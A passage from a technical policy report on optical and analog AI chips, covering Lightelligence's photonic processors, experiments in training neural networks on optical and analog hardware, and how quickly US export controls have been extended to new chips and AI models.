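Each round adds a correct digit if the multiplication that measures the error is precise. The team solved problems with 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision. They also used the method to separate signals in a wireless system with many antennas and matched a 32-bit digital processor after three rounds.

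This is an impressive answer to the usual objection that analog computing is inaccurate. But the claim that the chip is 1,000 times faster than a GPU is a projection for 128 × 128 matrices, while the experiment used 16 × 16 matrices. Neural networks also mainly multiply matrices rather than invert them. Some training methods use inverses, but developers of the largest models mostly rely on methods that don't. Tsinghua has separately developed a way to train optical systems using light.

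### What older factories can make

Lightelligence's profile on AASTOCKS describes its photonic units as "less constrained by process nodes", meaning they don't depend on the smallest transistors. PACE supports this, since Liu and colleagues report that its control chip uses a 28-nanometer process, compared with 12 nanometers for Lightmatter's. Chinese factories have made 28-nanometer chips for years. Transistors at 28 nanometers are planar, so PACE's control chip would not count toward performance density under 3A090.

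But a 28-nanometer factory can also make a digital accelerator. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), first used in 2015, had a 256 × 256 array of 8-bit multipliers, the same size as PACE 3's. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) gives its peak speed as 92 TOPS and its power draw in use as about 40 watts.

| Processor | Array | Speed (TOPS) | TOPS per watt |
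|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU, 2015, digital | 256 × 256 | 92 | 2.3 |
| PACE, 2021, optical | 64 × 64 | 8 | 2.4 |
| PACE 3, at 1 gigahertz | 256 × 256 | 131 | Not published |

PACE has almost the same efficiency as a digital chip from six years earlier with the same class of transistors. To free China from its manufacturing shortage, an optical chip has to beat the digital chips that the same factories could make. Lightelligence has shown such an advantage only for tasks where delay matters more than total speed.

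Optical parts are also large. PACE 2's chip holds 16,384 weights in 600 square millimeters. At the same density, PACE 3 would need 2,400 square millimeters, nearly three times the largest area that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. Lightelligence must have made the components smaller, split the array across several chips or joined several exposures together.

China could probably make enough optical wafers. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 90 chips the size of PACE 2's, so matching one Rubin GPU would take about six wafers, and matching 1 percent of Colossus 2 would take about 7,500. A large factory can process tens of thousands of wafers a month. But the 7,500 wafers would yield about 670,000 processors, each needing a control chip, a laser, precise packaging and calibration. At PACE's efficiency, the processors would draw about 9 megawatts, not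 counting their memory, which is as much as 1 percent of Colossus 2 draws.

The electronics become harder to build as the arrays grow. PACE already has thousands of connections between its optical and electronic chips. If every weight needs its own control voltage, a 256 × 256 array needs 65,536 of them, as well as fast converters for its inputs and outputs. These electronics benefit from the advanced processes that China has trouble obtaining.

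Memory is a bigger obstacle for large language models, because optical processors depend on HBM and the US restricts its export. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has been developing its own HBM, but digital accelerators also need it.

Analog computing in flash memory might suit China better. It needs much less HBM, and the Chinese company YMTC already makes 3D NAND flash in large volumes. If YMTC could adapt its factories to make the kind of analog array that DARPA has funded in the United States, it could in principle store billions of weights on one chip. YMTC would still have to solve the noise and conversion problems and turn a research array into a product.

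### Foreign suppliers and investors

Lightelligence has had supply problems even though its chips are far below the US thresholds. An unnamed foundry, "supplier F", handled PACE 2's most recent production run, which ended in June 2024. In March 2025, Lightelligence decided to move later projects to other foundries, citing the circumstances of PACE 2's wafer shipments. It has since completed a move to mainland China. According to the risk chapter, further US restrictions could force Lightelligence to repeat test runs and delay its products.

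The company also buys chip-design software from suppliers in China, Ireland and the United States. Its licenses run until the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027, and it planned to renew them in mid-2026. If it lost this software, access to older factories would not help, because it uses the software to design chips for them.

Low speed makes it legally easier to raise American money. US rules prohibit Americans from investing in Chinese companies that design chips above certain performance limits. Lightelligence's lawyers concluded that its chips were below those limits, so American investors only had to notify the Treasury. Now that the shares trade publicly, ordinary purchases generally don't require notification.

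### State funding and Chinese rules

Government grants to Lightelligence rose from RMB 13.9 million in 2023 to RMB 191.7 million in 2025, or 1.8 times its revenue that year. The company warns that losing this support could harm its business.

Provinces are funding photonics more broadly. In October 2024, Guangdong published an optical chip plan that aims for more than ten major technical breakthroughs, more than ten internationally competitive companies and an industry worth over RMB 100 billion by 2030. Much of the plan concerns communication and sensing, so it is not evidence of an equally large optical computing program. Nationally, the third phase of China's semiconductor investment fund, set up in 2024 with RMB 344 billion, can support the electronics and packaging that optical processors need. Members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department about Chinese photonics in 2024.

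China's own rules do little to restrict optical or analog chips. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public, whatever hardware runs them, and set no limit on chip performance. Other policies favor domestic hardware. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. This gives domestic suppliers a protected market, though Lightelligence still has to compete with Huawei in it.

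The Chinese government has also objected to the kind of mechanism the US Chip Security Act would require. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over possible tracking and remote-shutdown features in the H20 chip. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A Chinese supplier would therefore have a commercial reason to leave out any location check under US control, whether its chips computed with light or with ordinary transistors.

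## Experiments in training on optical and analog hardware

Nearly all the optical and analog chips that companies sell or plan to sell are for inference. A developer who bought them would still need GPUs to train a model, so limits on GPUs would limit frontier training. Researchers have tried to remove this dependence by training networks directly on optical and analog hardware. They have succeeded with tiny networks, but for larger ones they have relied on simulation or on a GPU for most of the computation.

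### What training adds to inference

Inference involves one large matrix calculation per layer, and training involves three. For example, the 2 × 2 layer has weights of 0.5 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.8 in the bottom row. If output 1 is too high by 0.1 and output 2 is too low by 0.2, the errors are 0.1 and −0.2.

1. In the forward pass, the hardware multiplies the inputs, 4 and 10, by the weights to get the outputs, 4 and 8.4.
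2. In the backward pass, it multiplies the errors by the same weights, taken by column instead of by row. Input 1 gets (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.1 × −0.2) = 0.03, and input 2 gets (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × −0.2) = −0.14. The previous layer treats these as its own errors.
3. To find the weight gradients, which show how to correct each weight, it multiplies every error by every input. The results are 0.4 and 1.0 for the top row, and −0.8 and −2.0 for the bottom row.

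All three take about the same amount of arithmetic. Computing the weight gradients also requires the layer's original inputs, which the system has to store until the errors arrive. At 1 megabyte per token, as in the earlier example of a 100-layer model, the inputs for a million tokens take up a terabyte of electronic memory.

Nonlinear functions complicate the backward pass too, because the hardware has to multiply each error by the slope of the function at the input it received in the forward pass. For a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

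### Updates smaller than one step

As the earlier example showed, an 8-bit memory cell with levels about 0.0039 apart loses a correction of 0.0004. Repeating that correction 100 times should lower a weight from 0.5 to 0.46, but a cell that rounds to the nearest level after each correction will still be at its starting value.

*Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a digital buffer that adds up the corrections. After ten corrections the total is 0.0040, slightly more than one level, so the controller sends the cell one electrical pulse and keeps the remainder. After 100 corrections the cell has received ten pulses and is very close to 0.46.

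The buffer also reduces wear. Training on 33 trillion tokens in batches of 33 million takes a million updates. The flash cells planned for Mythic's next chips can withstand 100,000 writes, so they would reach their limit a tenth of the way through the run if every update rewrote every cell. With one pulse for every ten updates, they would last for about the whole run, and a small pulse may do less damage than a full rewrite. Some other kinds of analog memory last much longer than flash.

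### Backpropagation inside an optical chip

Backpropagation, the standard training method, passes errors backward through the network layer by layer. Pai, Sun and colleagues (2022) carried out backpropagation's matrix steps with light in *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks*, published in *Science* in 2023.

The team used a mesh of interferometers, whose phase shifters set the weights. Light can cross the mesh in either direction, and going backward through the same settings gives the multiplication by columns that the backward pass needs. To find the gradient for each phase shifter, the team:

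1. sent the input forward and measured the light's power at every phase shifter
2. sent the error backward and measured the power again
3. sent a combination of the two signals forward, measured the power once more, and subtracted the forward and backward readings from the combined one

The subtraction works because the forward and backward signals interfere at a phase shifter. If their amplitudes are 3 and 2 and they are in step, the combined power is (3 + 2)² = 25. Subtracting the separate powers, 9 and 4, leaves 12, which is twice the product of 3 and 2. The chip therefore multiplies the error by the input without a digital multiplier.

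The network had three layers, each a 4 × 4 matrix, which the team ran in turn on the same mesh. The team trained it on 200 points to tell whether a point on a plane fell inside a circle, and it classified 96 percent of the 50 test points correctly. On a harder pattern of two crescents, errors in measuring phase limited accuracy on the training points to 87 percent, compared with 95 percent when the team substituted the correct phases.

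A computer handled the nonlinear functions, their slopes and the final updates. Some runs took up to 31 hours, mainly because a camera on a moving stage had to photograph every part of the chip. Built-in detectors would remove that delay, but a 1,024 × 1,024 mesh would need about a million of them. The measured gradients became less accurate as the network approached its best settings, when the remaining corrections are smallest.

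### Putting the nonlinear functions on the chip

Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs went further with a smaller network, building the forward and backward paths side by side on one silicon chip. *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim, 2025) describes the work, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

Their nonlinear element is a light attenuator driven by an amplifier. At low gain, the transmitted light stays near zero and then rises with the input, like ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. At high gain, it jumps from off to on, like ReLU's slope. The same type of device can therefore compute both the function and its slope, which Pai and colleagues left to a computer.

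The chip has 24 weights. It learned from 50 data points and classified a set of 200 with up to 92.5 percent accuracy. A microcontroller still stored the data and weights, applied the final nonlinear function and calculated the overall error.

The experiment is good evidence that training on the chip can compensate for manufacturing differences. When the team trained the network on a computer and copied the weights over, accuracy varied widely between trials because no two optical components behave exactly alike. Training on the chip corrected for those differences, and the network matched an ideal digital one. But Ashtiani and colleagues write that a large photonic processor able to compete with GPUs "seems to be a distant goal."

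*A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes a similar result with a faster material. Its 16 × 16 optical core performed the forward pass, the backward pass and the multiplications for the gradients. The core is much larger than Nokia's, but the task was still tiny. A two-layer network learned XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, from 200 noisy examples.

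### Avoiding the backward pass

Sending light backward requires precise alignment, so several groups have looked for ways to train with forward passes alone. *Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from Tsinghua University that relies on symmetry. Light undergoes the same change travelling from point A to point B as from B to A. If the optical system is also a mirror image of itself, an error sent in at the front comes out in the pattern that a backward pass would have produced. The team could therefore use the same light source and sensors for both the data and the errors.

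An eight-layer optical network designed on a computer to sort small pictures of clothing should have been 96 percent accurate, but it reached only 58.8 percent on the real equipment. Training on the equipment raised this to 92.5 percent. On color photographs in four categories, a four-layer network reached about 60 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. That network's nonlinear steps were partly electronic or numerical.

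Tsinghua University announced the system as Taichi-II, a training chip that ended the "dependence on GPU offline modeling." The phrase refers to using GPUs to simulate optical equipment, a slow and inaccurate process that isn't part of training a language model on GPUs.

Another approach is to nudge the weights and see whether the result improves. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) applies this to a network with 1,796 adjustable parameters. Nudging each one up and down separately would take 3,592 passes per update, so the method nudges them all at once in random directions, which takes only a few passes regardless of the number of parameters. After initial training on a computer, the network read handwritten digits with 94.49 percent accuracy in a simulation of the chip, which the team had not yet manufactured.

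The small number of passes is a misleading sign of how well this would scale. Each pass measures the combined effect of all the nudges, so with more parameters it gives less information about each one, and training generally needs more updates. With a trillion weights, there would be almost no useful signal.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Bio-inspired backpropagation-free training for optical neural networks*, gave each layer its own target instead of an error from the next layer. Each layer learns locally, so the system does not need a backward light path that precisely mirrors the forward one. A simpler solution is to run the forward pass on the physical hardware and the backward pass on a computer. Wright and colleagues introduced this hybrid method in 2022, according to *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence*. It tolerates imperfect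 optics well, but a digital processor does about two-thirds of the training arithmetic.

### Random feedback in a billion-parameter model

The largest network trained with help from optics used LightOn's processor. Its fixed random weights suit few AI tasks, but they are what a method called direct feedback alignment needs:

1. A GPU runs the forward pass and calculates the error at the output.
2. The optical processor multiplies this error by a fixed random matrix.
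3. Every layer, or block of layers, receives its own part of the result at the same time and uses it as its error signal.

Ordinary backpropagation passes the error back through the network's actual weights, one layer at a time. A network can still learn from random feedback, because its forward weights adjust during training until the feedback moves them in a useful direction.

In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.07-billion-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The optical signal directly guided 330 million of the parameters. The optical processor encodes errors as patterns of −1, 0 and 1 on an array of tiny mirrors, shines a laser through a scattering material and records the result with a camera. It accepts up to a million inputs, runs 340 times per second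 at that size and draws less than 30 watts.

The model learned from 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue and produced text in the form of a script, though its lines had little logical connection. The team shortened its context to 24 tokens to limit the number of optical operations. Training took about 20 hours, compared with about 2 hours for ordinary backpropagation on a GPU.

The language task used matrices of about 1,000 × 1,000, far too small to benefit from a processor built for millions of inputs. In a speed test on a network with 96 layers of 3,080 neurons, the optical method took 13.09 milliseconds per example, compared with 13.39 for backpropagation. Wang and colleagues expect the optical method to save around 24 percent of training time at very large scales.

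Even if optics computed the error signals instantly, training would be at most 1.5 times faster, because the GPU would still run the forward pass and calculate the weight gradients, which make up about two-thirds of the arithmetic. In a Transformer the speedup is smaller still, since the GPU also runs ordinary backpropagation inside each block. A developer would need nearly as many GPUs as before, and would have to use an algorithm that has not matched backpropagation at the frontier.

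### Uneven and inconsistent memory cells

Analog memory arrays handle the backward pass easily, because applying voltages to the output wires and reading the currents on the input wires multiplies by the transpose of the weight matrix. The difficult part of training is changing the weights.

A typical memory cell responds unevenly to pulses. If each upward pulse moves it 1 percent of the way toward 1 and each downward pulse moves it 1 percent of the way toward 0, then at 0.8 an upward pulse adds 0.002 and a downward pulse removes 0.008. Noise in the training data causes many pulses in both directions, so the stored weight drifts toward 0.5, where the two steps are equal, even if the data gives no reason to change it. According to *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays* (2019), the effect is like giving the network a second, unintended goal that competes with the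 real one. Cells also differ, so one may settle at 0.4 and its neighbor at 0.6.

That paper introduced the Tiki-Taka algorithm, which makes use of the slide. It uses one array for the weights and another to collect gradients, and treats each gradient cell's balance point as zero, so random pulses pull the cell toward "no change" while a consistent gradient pushes it away. A later version adds readings from the gradient array to a digital record and sends a pulse to the weight array only when an entry passes a threshold.

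In simulations of handwritten-digit recognition, *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (2024) found that Tiki-Taka lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy compared with digital training. Pulsing the weights directly reduced accuracy by more than 6 points on one type of network.

The system has to know each cell's balance point, however. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*, found that errors of only a few percent in these reference values badly reduced accuracy. They offered two remedies:

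- The system can periodically reverse the sign of the incoming gradients and reverse it back when reading the result. If the true gradient is 1 and the reference is off by 3, the readings are 1 + 3 = 4 and then −(−1 + 3) = −2. They average 1, so the mistake cancels.
- It can estimate the reference continuously from the cell's own recent readings. This method, called AGAD, does not need any stored reference values.

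Both methods calculate gradients in the array. For a 1,000 × 1,000 array, they need only a few thousand digital operations for each example, while calculating the gradients digitally takes at least a million multiplications. Rasch and colleagues estimate that this makes the methods about 100 times faster.

Lee, Solomon and colleagues (2026) have since run AGAD on a physical array for the first time, as reported in *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array*. The array learned to reproduce a given set of weights with a low final error. This confirms that the algorithm can run on real cells, but the team had not yet used it to train a neural network on data.

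### Bringing the gradients back to digital hardware

Wu and colleagues have extended analog training to much larger models by giving up some of that speed. Their design runs the forward and backward passes in the arrays but calculates the weight gradients digitally. Tayfun Gokmen of IBM, who helped develop the all-analog methods, co-wrote the paper.

One argument is that gradients need precision because the contributions from different training examples mostly cancel out. Suppose one example pushes a weight up by 10.0 and another pushes it down by 9.9. The correct total is 0.1, but a common 8-bit number format can only represent whole numbers in that range, so 9.9 rounds to 10 and the total becomes zero. In a small digital test, reducing weights or activations to 8 bits did almost no harm, but reducing gradients to 8 bits ruined training.

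The team simulated Transformers with up to 123.6 million parameters, using measurements of real electrochemical memory cells. The largest trained on 2.4 billion tokens. Earlier analog methods failed completely on these models. The new design worked, but with a lasting performance gap relative to digital training. In one comparison, the analog model's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 130 equally likely options, compared with 95 for the digital model.

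Analog training improved with model size at nearly the same rate as digital training. Prediction error fell in proportion to *N*^−0.231 for analog and *N*^−0.238 for digital, where *N* is the number of parameters. If those trends continued to a trillion parameters, the ratio of analog to digital error would grow by only about 7 percent. That is encouraging, but the fit rests on five model sizes, each trained once, and the extrapolation covers nearly four orders of magnitude.

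The simulation also assumed 16-bit converters on the way into the arrays and 9-bit converters on the way out. Converters that precise use a lot of energy, which the team did not model. The results therefore show that analog training can work at this size, but not that it would save power.

### The distance to the frontier

The leading American companies rarely publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, a Chinese model released with open weights in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters. The table compares it with the main training experiments:

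| Experiment | Weights | Hardware | Orders of magnitude below 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashtiani and colleagues | 24 | Optical chip and microcontroller | 11 |
| Pai and colleagues | Three 4 × 4 matrices | Optical chip and computer | 10 |
| Largest on physical analog memory | 205,000 | Phase-change memory and computer | 7 |
| Xue and colleagues | Millions | Free-space optics and computer | about 6 |
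| Wu and colleagues | 123.6 million | Simulated analog memory | 4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.07 billion | GPU and optical processor | 3 |

The largest network trained on physical analog memory dates from 2018, according to a survey by Wu and colleagues that counts only networks whose layers all ran in analog arrays. Simulated networks have grown several hundredfold in the eight years since.

The gap is wider in computation, because larger models are also trained on more data. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest simulated analog run comes to about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than a million times fewer. A run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ would use about 30 times as many operations as Kimi K2's.

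Recent work has solved problems including on-chip nonlinear functions and stable training of Transformers on imperfect cells, but it has not yet produced a physical machine that trains even a small language model without a GPU.

### Low-precision and hybrid training

Digital training now uses much less precise numbers, which suggests that analog errors might matter less than they once did. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications in training its V3 model, released in 2024. In 2025, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format. These results also suggest that Wu and colleagues' 8-bit gradient test was too pessimistic. They appear to have rounded the gradients without the scale factors that large developers apply to small blocks of numbers.

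Low-precision digital training still adds up the products of its multiplications accurately and keeps a more precise master copy of the weights. Its rounding errors are also predictable, while analog errors vary with temperature, age and the individual cell. Each reduction in precision also makes GPUs faster, so analog hardware has more speed to match.

Hybrid systems have a better chance. Keeping the master weights in digital memory takes surprisingly little hardware. For a trillion parameters, the master copy and the two running averages that a typical training algorithm keeps take up about 12 terabytes. A run that makes a million updates in 100 days has to read and rewrite this data every 9 seconds, which takes about 2.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A single Rubin GPU's memory has nearly eight times that bandwidth, although it holds far less than 12 terabytes.

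If digital hardware calculates the weight gradients, it does at least a third of the training arithmetic, plus attention and the nonlinear steps. Even a perfect analog system of this kind would therefore cut the need for GPUs by a factor of three at most. A developer that would otherwise need a cluster the size of Colossus 2 would still need the equivalent of about 370,000 H100s.

An optical design like Ceres's, which streams both inputs and weights as light, could in principle calculate the gradients too. It has no weight-storing devices to wear out, and it can multiply errors by inputs as easily as inputs by weights. However, Ceres's reported accuracy was about 6 bits, and its language-model demonstration ran an already trained model.

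Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, is a more realistic use for analog arrays. A developer can leave the main weights fixed in the arrays and train a small set of additional weights digitally. If the additional weights make up 1 percent of the model, their gradients take very little computation, and the arrays can do most of the forward and backward passes. The backward pass requires an array that works in both directions, so a chip sold for inference might not be suitable. Fine-tuning also needs a strong model to start from.

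### How much an inference-only chip would matter

Inference suits analog hardware because a trained model uses the same weights for every token. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, proposes loading these weights into memory arrays once and computing attention on a small digital unit or a separate rewritable array. Noise and, for most optical designs, memory bandwidth would still limit performance. But a good inference chip would have a large market and could indirectly affect training.

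Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses 60 percent of them for inference. If optical or analog chips took over all that work, the developer could use every GPU for training, 2.5 times as many as before. Export controls that limited the developer to 100,000 GPUs would then be much weaker, even though the new chips could not train anything.

Some of this inference is part of developing a model. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer trains the model to make successful attempts more likely. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight, and training on it takes about 6. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. If it trains on only one attempt in four, generation takes 8 operations for every 6 in training, or 57 percent of the total. Generation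 can take a larger share of the time, because it often leaves a GPU waiting for data from memory.

Analog chips could do this work without wearing out quickly. If a reinforcement learning run updates the model 10,000 times and rewrites the arrays after each update, flash cells that survive 100,000 writes would last ten runs.

Noise is a more serious problem. Many reinforcement learning methods assume that the model generating the attempts is the same as the one being trained, but an analog copy gives each token a slightly different probability. Differences of about 5 percent per token in random directions can compound to a factor of about 150 in the probability of a 10,000-token answer. Developers can correct for small mismatches, which also occur between digital systems, but the correction becomes unreliable when the factor is that large. A simpler method that would tolerate the noise better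 is to keep only the answers that pass an objective test, such as running the code or checking the proof, and train on them as ordinary examples.

Inference-only chips would therefore be most useful to developers that already have many GPUs. A company or country with none could not use them to train a frontier model, but it could run one that someone else had trained, and anyone can download the weights of strong open models. With enough fast inference chips, it could run thousands of copies for research, software development or cyberattacks, and controls on training hardware would not prevent this.

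## How quickly regulators could extend the rules

The US Commerce Department can close a gap in export controls within days by contacting a manufacturer, but it has left some gaps open for years after learning about them. How long a fast optical or analog chip stayed outside the rules would depend mostly on whether officials saw a reason to hurry.

| Gap or technology | Clock starts | Controls begin | Time |
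|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos | June 2026 | 2 months |
| NVIDIA's A800 and H800 | October 2022, when BIS issued the limits they stayed under | October 2023 | 12 months |
| NVIDIA's H20 | October 2023, when BIS issued the limits it stayed under | April 2025 | 18 months |
| Remote use of chips in overseas data centers | October 2023, when BIS asked for comments | November 2026 | 37 months |
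| Quantum computers | November 2018, when BIS named them as a candidate | September 2024 | 70 months |
| Photonic chips | October 2024, when two members of Congress asked for controls | None found by early December 2026 | 25 months so far |

### Chips that stayed just under the limits

NVIDIA disclosed in August 2022 that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 GPUs to China, according to Gamers Nexus. The general rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed about five weeks later. NVIDIA then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which were nearly as fast at AI arithmetic but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them under the rule's data-transfer limit.

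BIS closed this gap a year later by rewriting 3A090, but Chinese companies had already bought a lot of hardware. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that China's internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, equivalent to roughly 31,000 H100s at 8 bits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after BIS had restricted the chip.

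The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew that buyers stockpile when they see a rule coming. When companies asked for longer notice, it replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers. It gave most of the 2023 changes a 30-day delay, but NVIDIA disclosed that officials had told it on October 23, 2023, within a week of the rule's release, to apply the new limits to its main data-center GPUs immediately.

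NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold in one of the new paragraphs. Its die measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of 2.9. Chips with a TPP below 2,400 fall under 3A090 only if their performance density is at least 3.2. But the H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than an H100, which makes it very good at inference.

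### Direct notices

BIS restricted the H20 without changing 3A090. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed to investors that officials told it on April 9, 2025, that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other circuit that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Commerce also restricted AMD's MI308, according to Nellis and Freifeld in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

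The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the rules for such notices in *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. BIS can require a license for any item under its jurisdiction if it sees an unacceptable risk that a particular customer will use the item for one of several purposes, including a supercomputer in China. An official can give the notice orally if a signed version follows within two working days. Commerce has used such notices fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Egan's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

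This power is the best tool BIS has against an optical or analog chip. It applies to any item, so nobody would have to settle whether the chip contained a "digital processing unit". Very few companies make these accelerators, and BIS could write to all the American ones within a day.

BIS might find a notice harder to justify than it did for the H20. In that case it cited the risk of use in a supercomputer, and about 4,500 H20s are enough to meet its definition of one. Low-precision analog accelerators don't count toward that definition, so BIS would have to argue that the chips were going into a machine with enough conventional processors to qualify, or choose another ground, such as use by a foreign military intelligence service. A notice also binds only the company that receives it, so if BIS sent one to Neurophos, Ceres could keep shipping until it received its own.

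### The order to Anthropic

Commerce went much further on June 12, 2026, when it applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls this sequence a stark contradiction. Anthropic needed a license before it could give any foreign person access to either model. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

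Before this directive, Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS had also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Commerce ended the directive on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

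Counting light-based multiplications toward TPP would be a modest interpretation compared with treating access to a chatbot as an export. A department that can do the latter is unlikely to leave a chip unregulated because it computes with light.

But Commerce had an unusually strong reason to act. Another American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws. No optical chip has alarmed officials as much. Informal controls also leave companies unsure what is covered. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models in October, and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

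### Quantum computers

In September 2024, BIS added quantum computers to the control list, when they had almost no commercial use. Regulators can therefore restrict a type of computer before it becomes useful. The control depends on both the machine's size and its accuracy. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, is covered only if its error rate on basic two-qubit operations is at most one in 10,000. The permitted error rate rises with the number of qubits, and machines with 2,000 or more are covered regardless of their error rate. A similar scale could work for analog chips, which also trade size against accuracy.

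The precedent is less encouraging on speed, because BIS took nearly six years to write the quantum entry after naming quantum computing as a candidate for control in a November 2018 notice. The same notice named "memory-centric logic", a category that would include computing inside memory.

Agreeing on controls with allies is part of the difficulty. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the source of many entries on Western control lists, changes its list only by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes. Britain, France, Spain and Canada avoided the need for consensus by adopting matching quantum controls under their own laws, before the United States did. The EU added such controls to its common list in November 2025, 14 months after the American rule. European governments could control fast optical chips the same way, but until all of them had acted, a buyer could look for a supplier in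 a country that had not.

### The 2024 photonics letter

In October 2024 the House China committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the commerce secretary to act on photonics, warning that the technology could end up "rendering moot the October 7, 2022, export control rules". The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary of Commerce Encouraging Restrictions of Advanced Photonic Semiconductor Technology* (2024) cites unnamed experts who believe photonic chips could be 1,000 times faster than electronic ones. Published comparisons that show speedups on that scale mostly use small tasks that leave a GPU idle.

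According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar*, the two members asked Commerce to investigate leading Chinese photonics companies, to consider adding silicon photonics equipment and products to the control list by name, and to answer their questions by December 1. The committee's summary describes photonics as a way to transmit information, so a rule written in response might have covered optical links but not optical processors. The 2022 rule that worried them had covered photonic computing until BIS rewrote it.

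Commerce does not appear to have taken any public action on photonic computing since the letter. A new administration took office 12 weeks later. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes BIS as relatively inactive for most of the following year and a half, with high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. BIS also had little to control, because no photonic accelerator on sale came near the thresholds. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what BIS would do about a fast photonic accelerator.

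The delay over remote access is more worrying, because Chinese companies were already using that gap. In October 2023, BIS cited reports that they were running restricted chips in data centers outside China, and it asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules. The resulting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came just over three years later. But it took effect only three days after BIS filed it on November 16, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The public has 60 days to comment while the rule is in force. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

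### Rules against production schedules

New accelerators also take years to reach the market. Ceres expects to reach volume production about two years after its December 2026 funding. EnCharge had not announced a general release date 18 months after unveiling the EN100, and Lightelligence has not mass-produced an optical processor in the five years since it released PACE.

Whether BIS could finish a rule in time depends on when it starts. It took 12 months with the A800. At that pace, if it had started when Ceres announced its funding, it would finish before the company's partners receive evaluation chips in early 2028. If it waited for volume production, it would finish in late 2029.

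The damage from a late rule depends on how many chips the manufacturer can ship in the meantime. Suppose Ceres sold 1,000 chips a month to restricted buyers for a year, each with a TPP of about 21,000, the lower of the estimates from its published figures. Those 12,000 chips would have about 1.4 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. If growth continues at the recent rate, the largest data center in late 2029 will have about 35 times the computing power Colossus 2 has today, and the chips would equal 0.04 percent of it.

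NVIDIA could fill an order for 100,000 A800s within a year because it already had suppliers, customers and software. A startup has none of these at that scale. The danger would be much greater if a large chipmaker adopted an optical or analog design, or if BIS took as long to act as it did on remote access. At 10,000 chips a month, a 37-month delay would let through 370,000 chips, or about 44 percent of the present Colossus 2. Those chips could run a very large number of copies of a strong model, even if frontier clusters were far larger by then.

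### Ways to restore coverage

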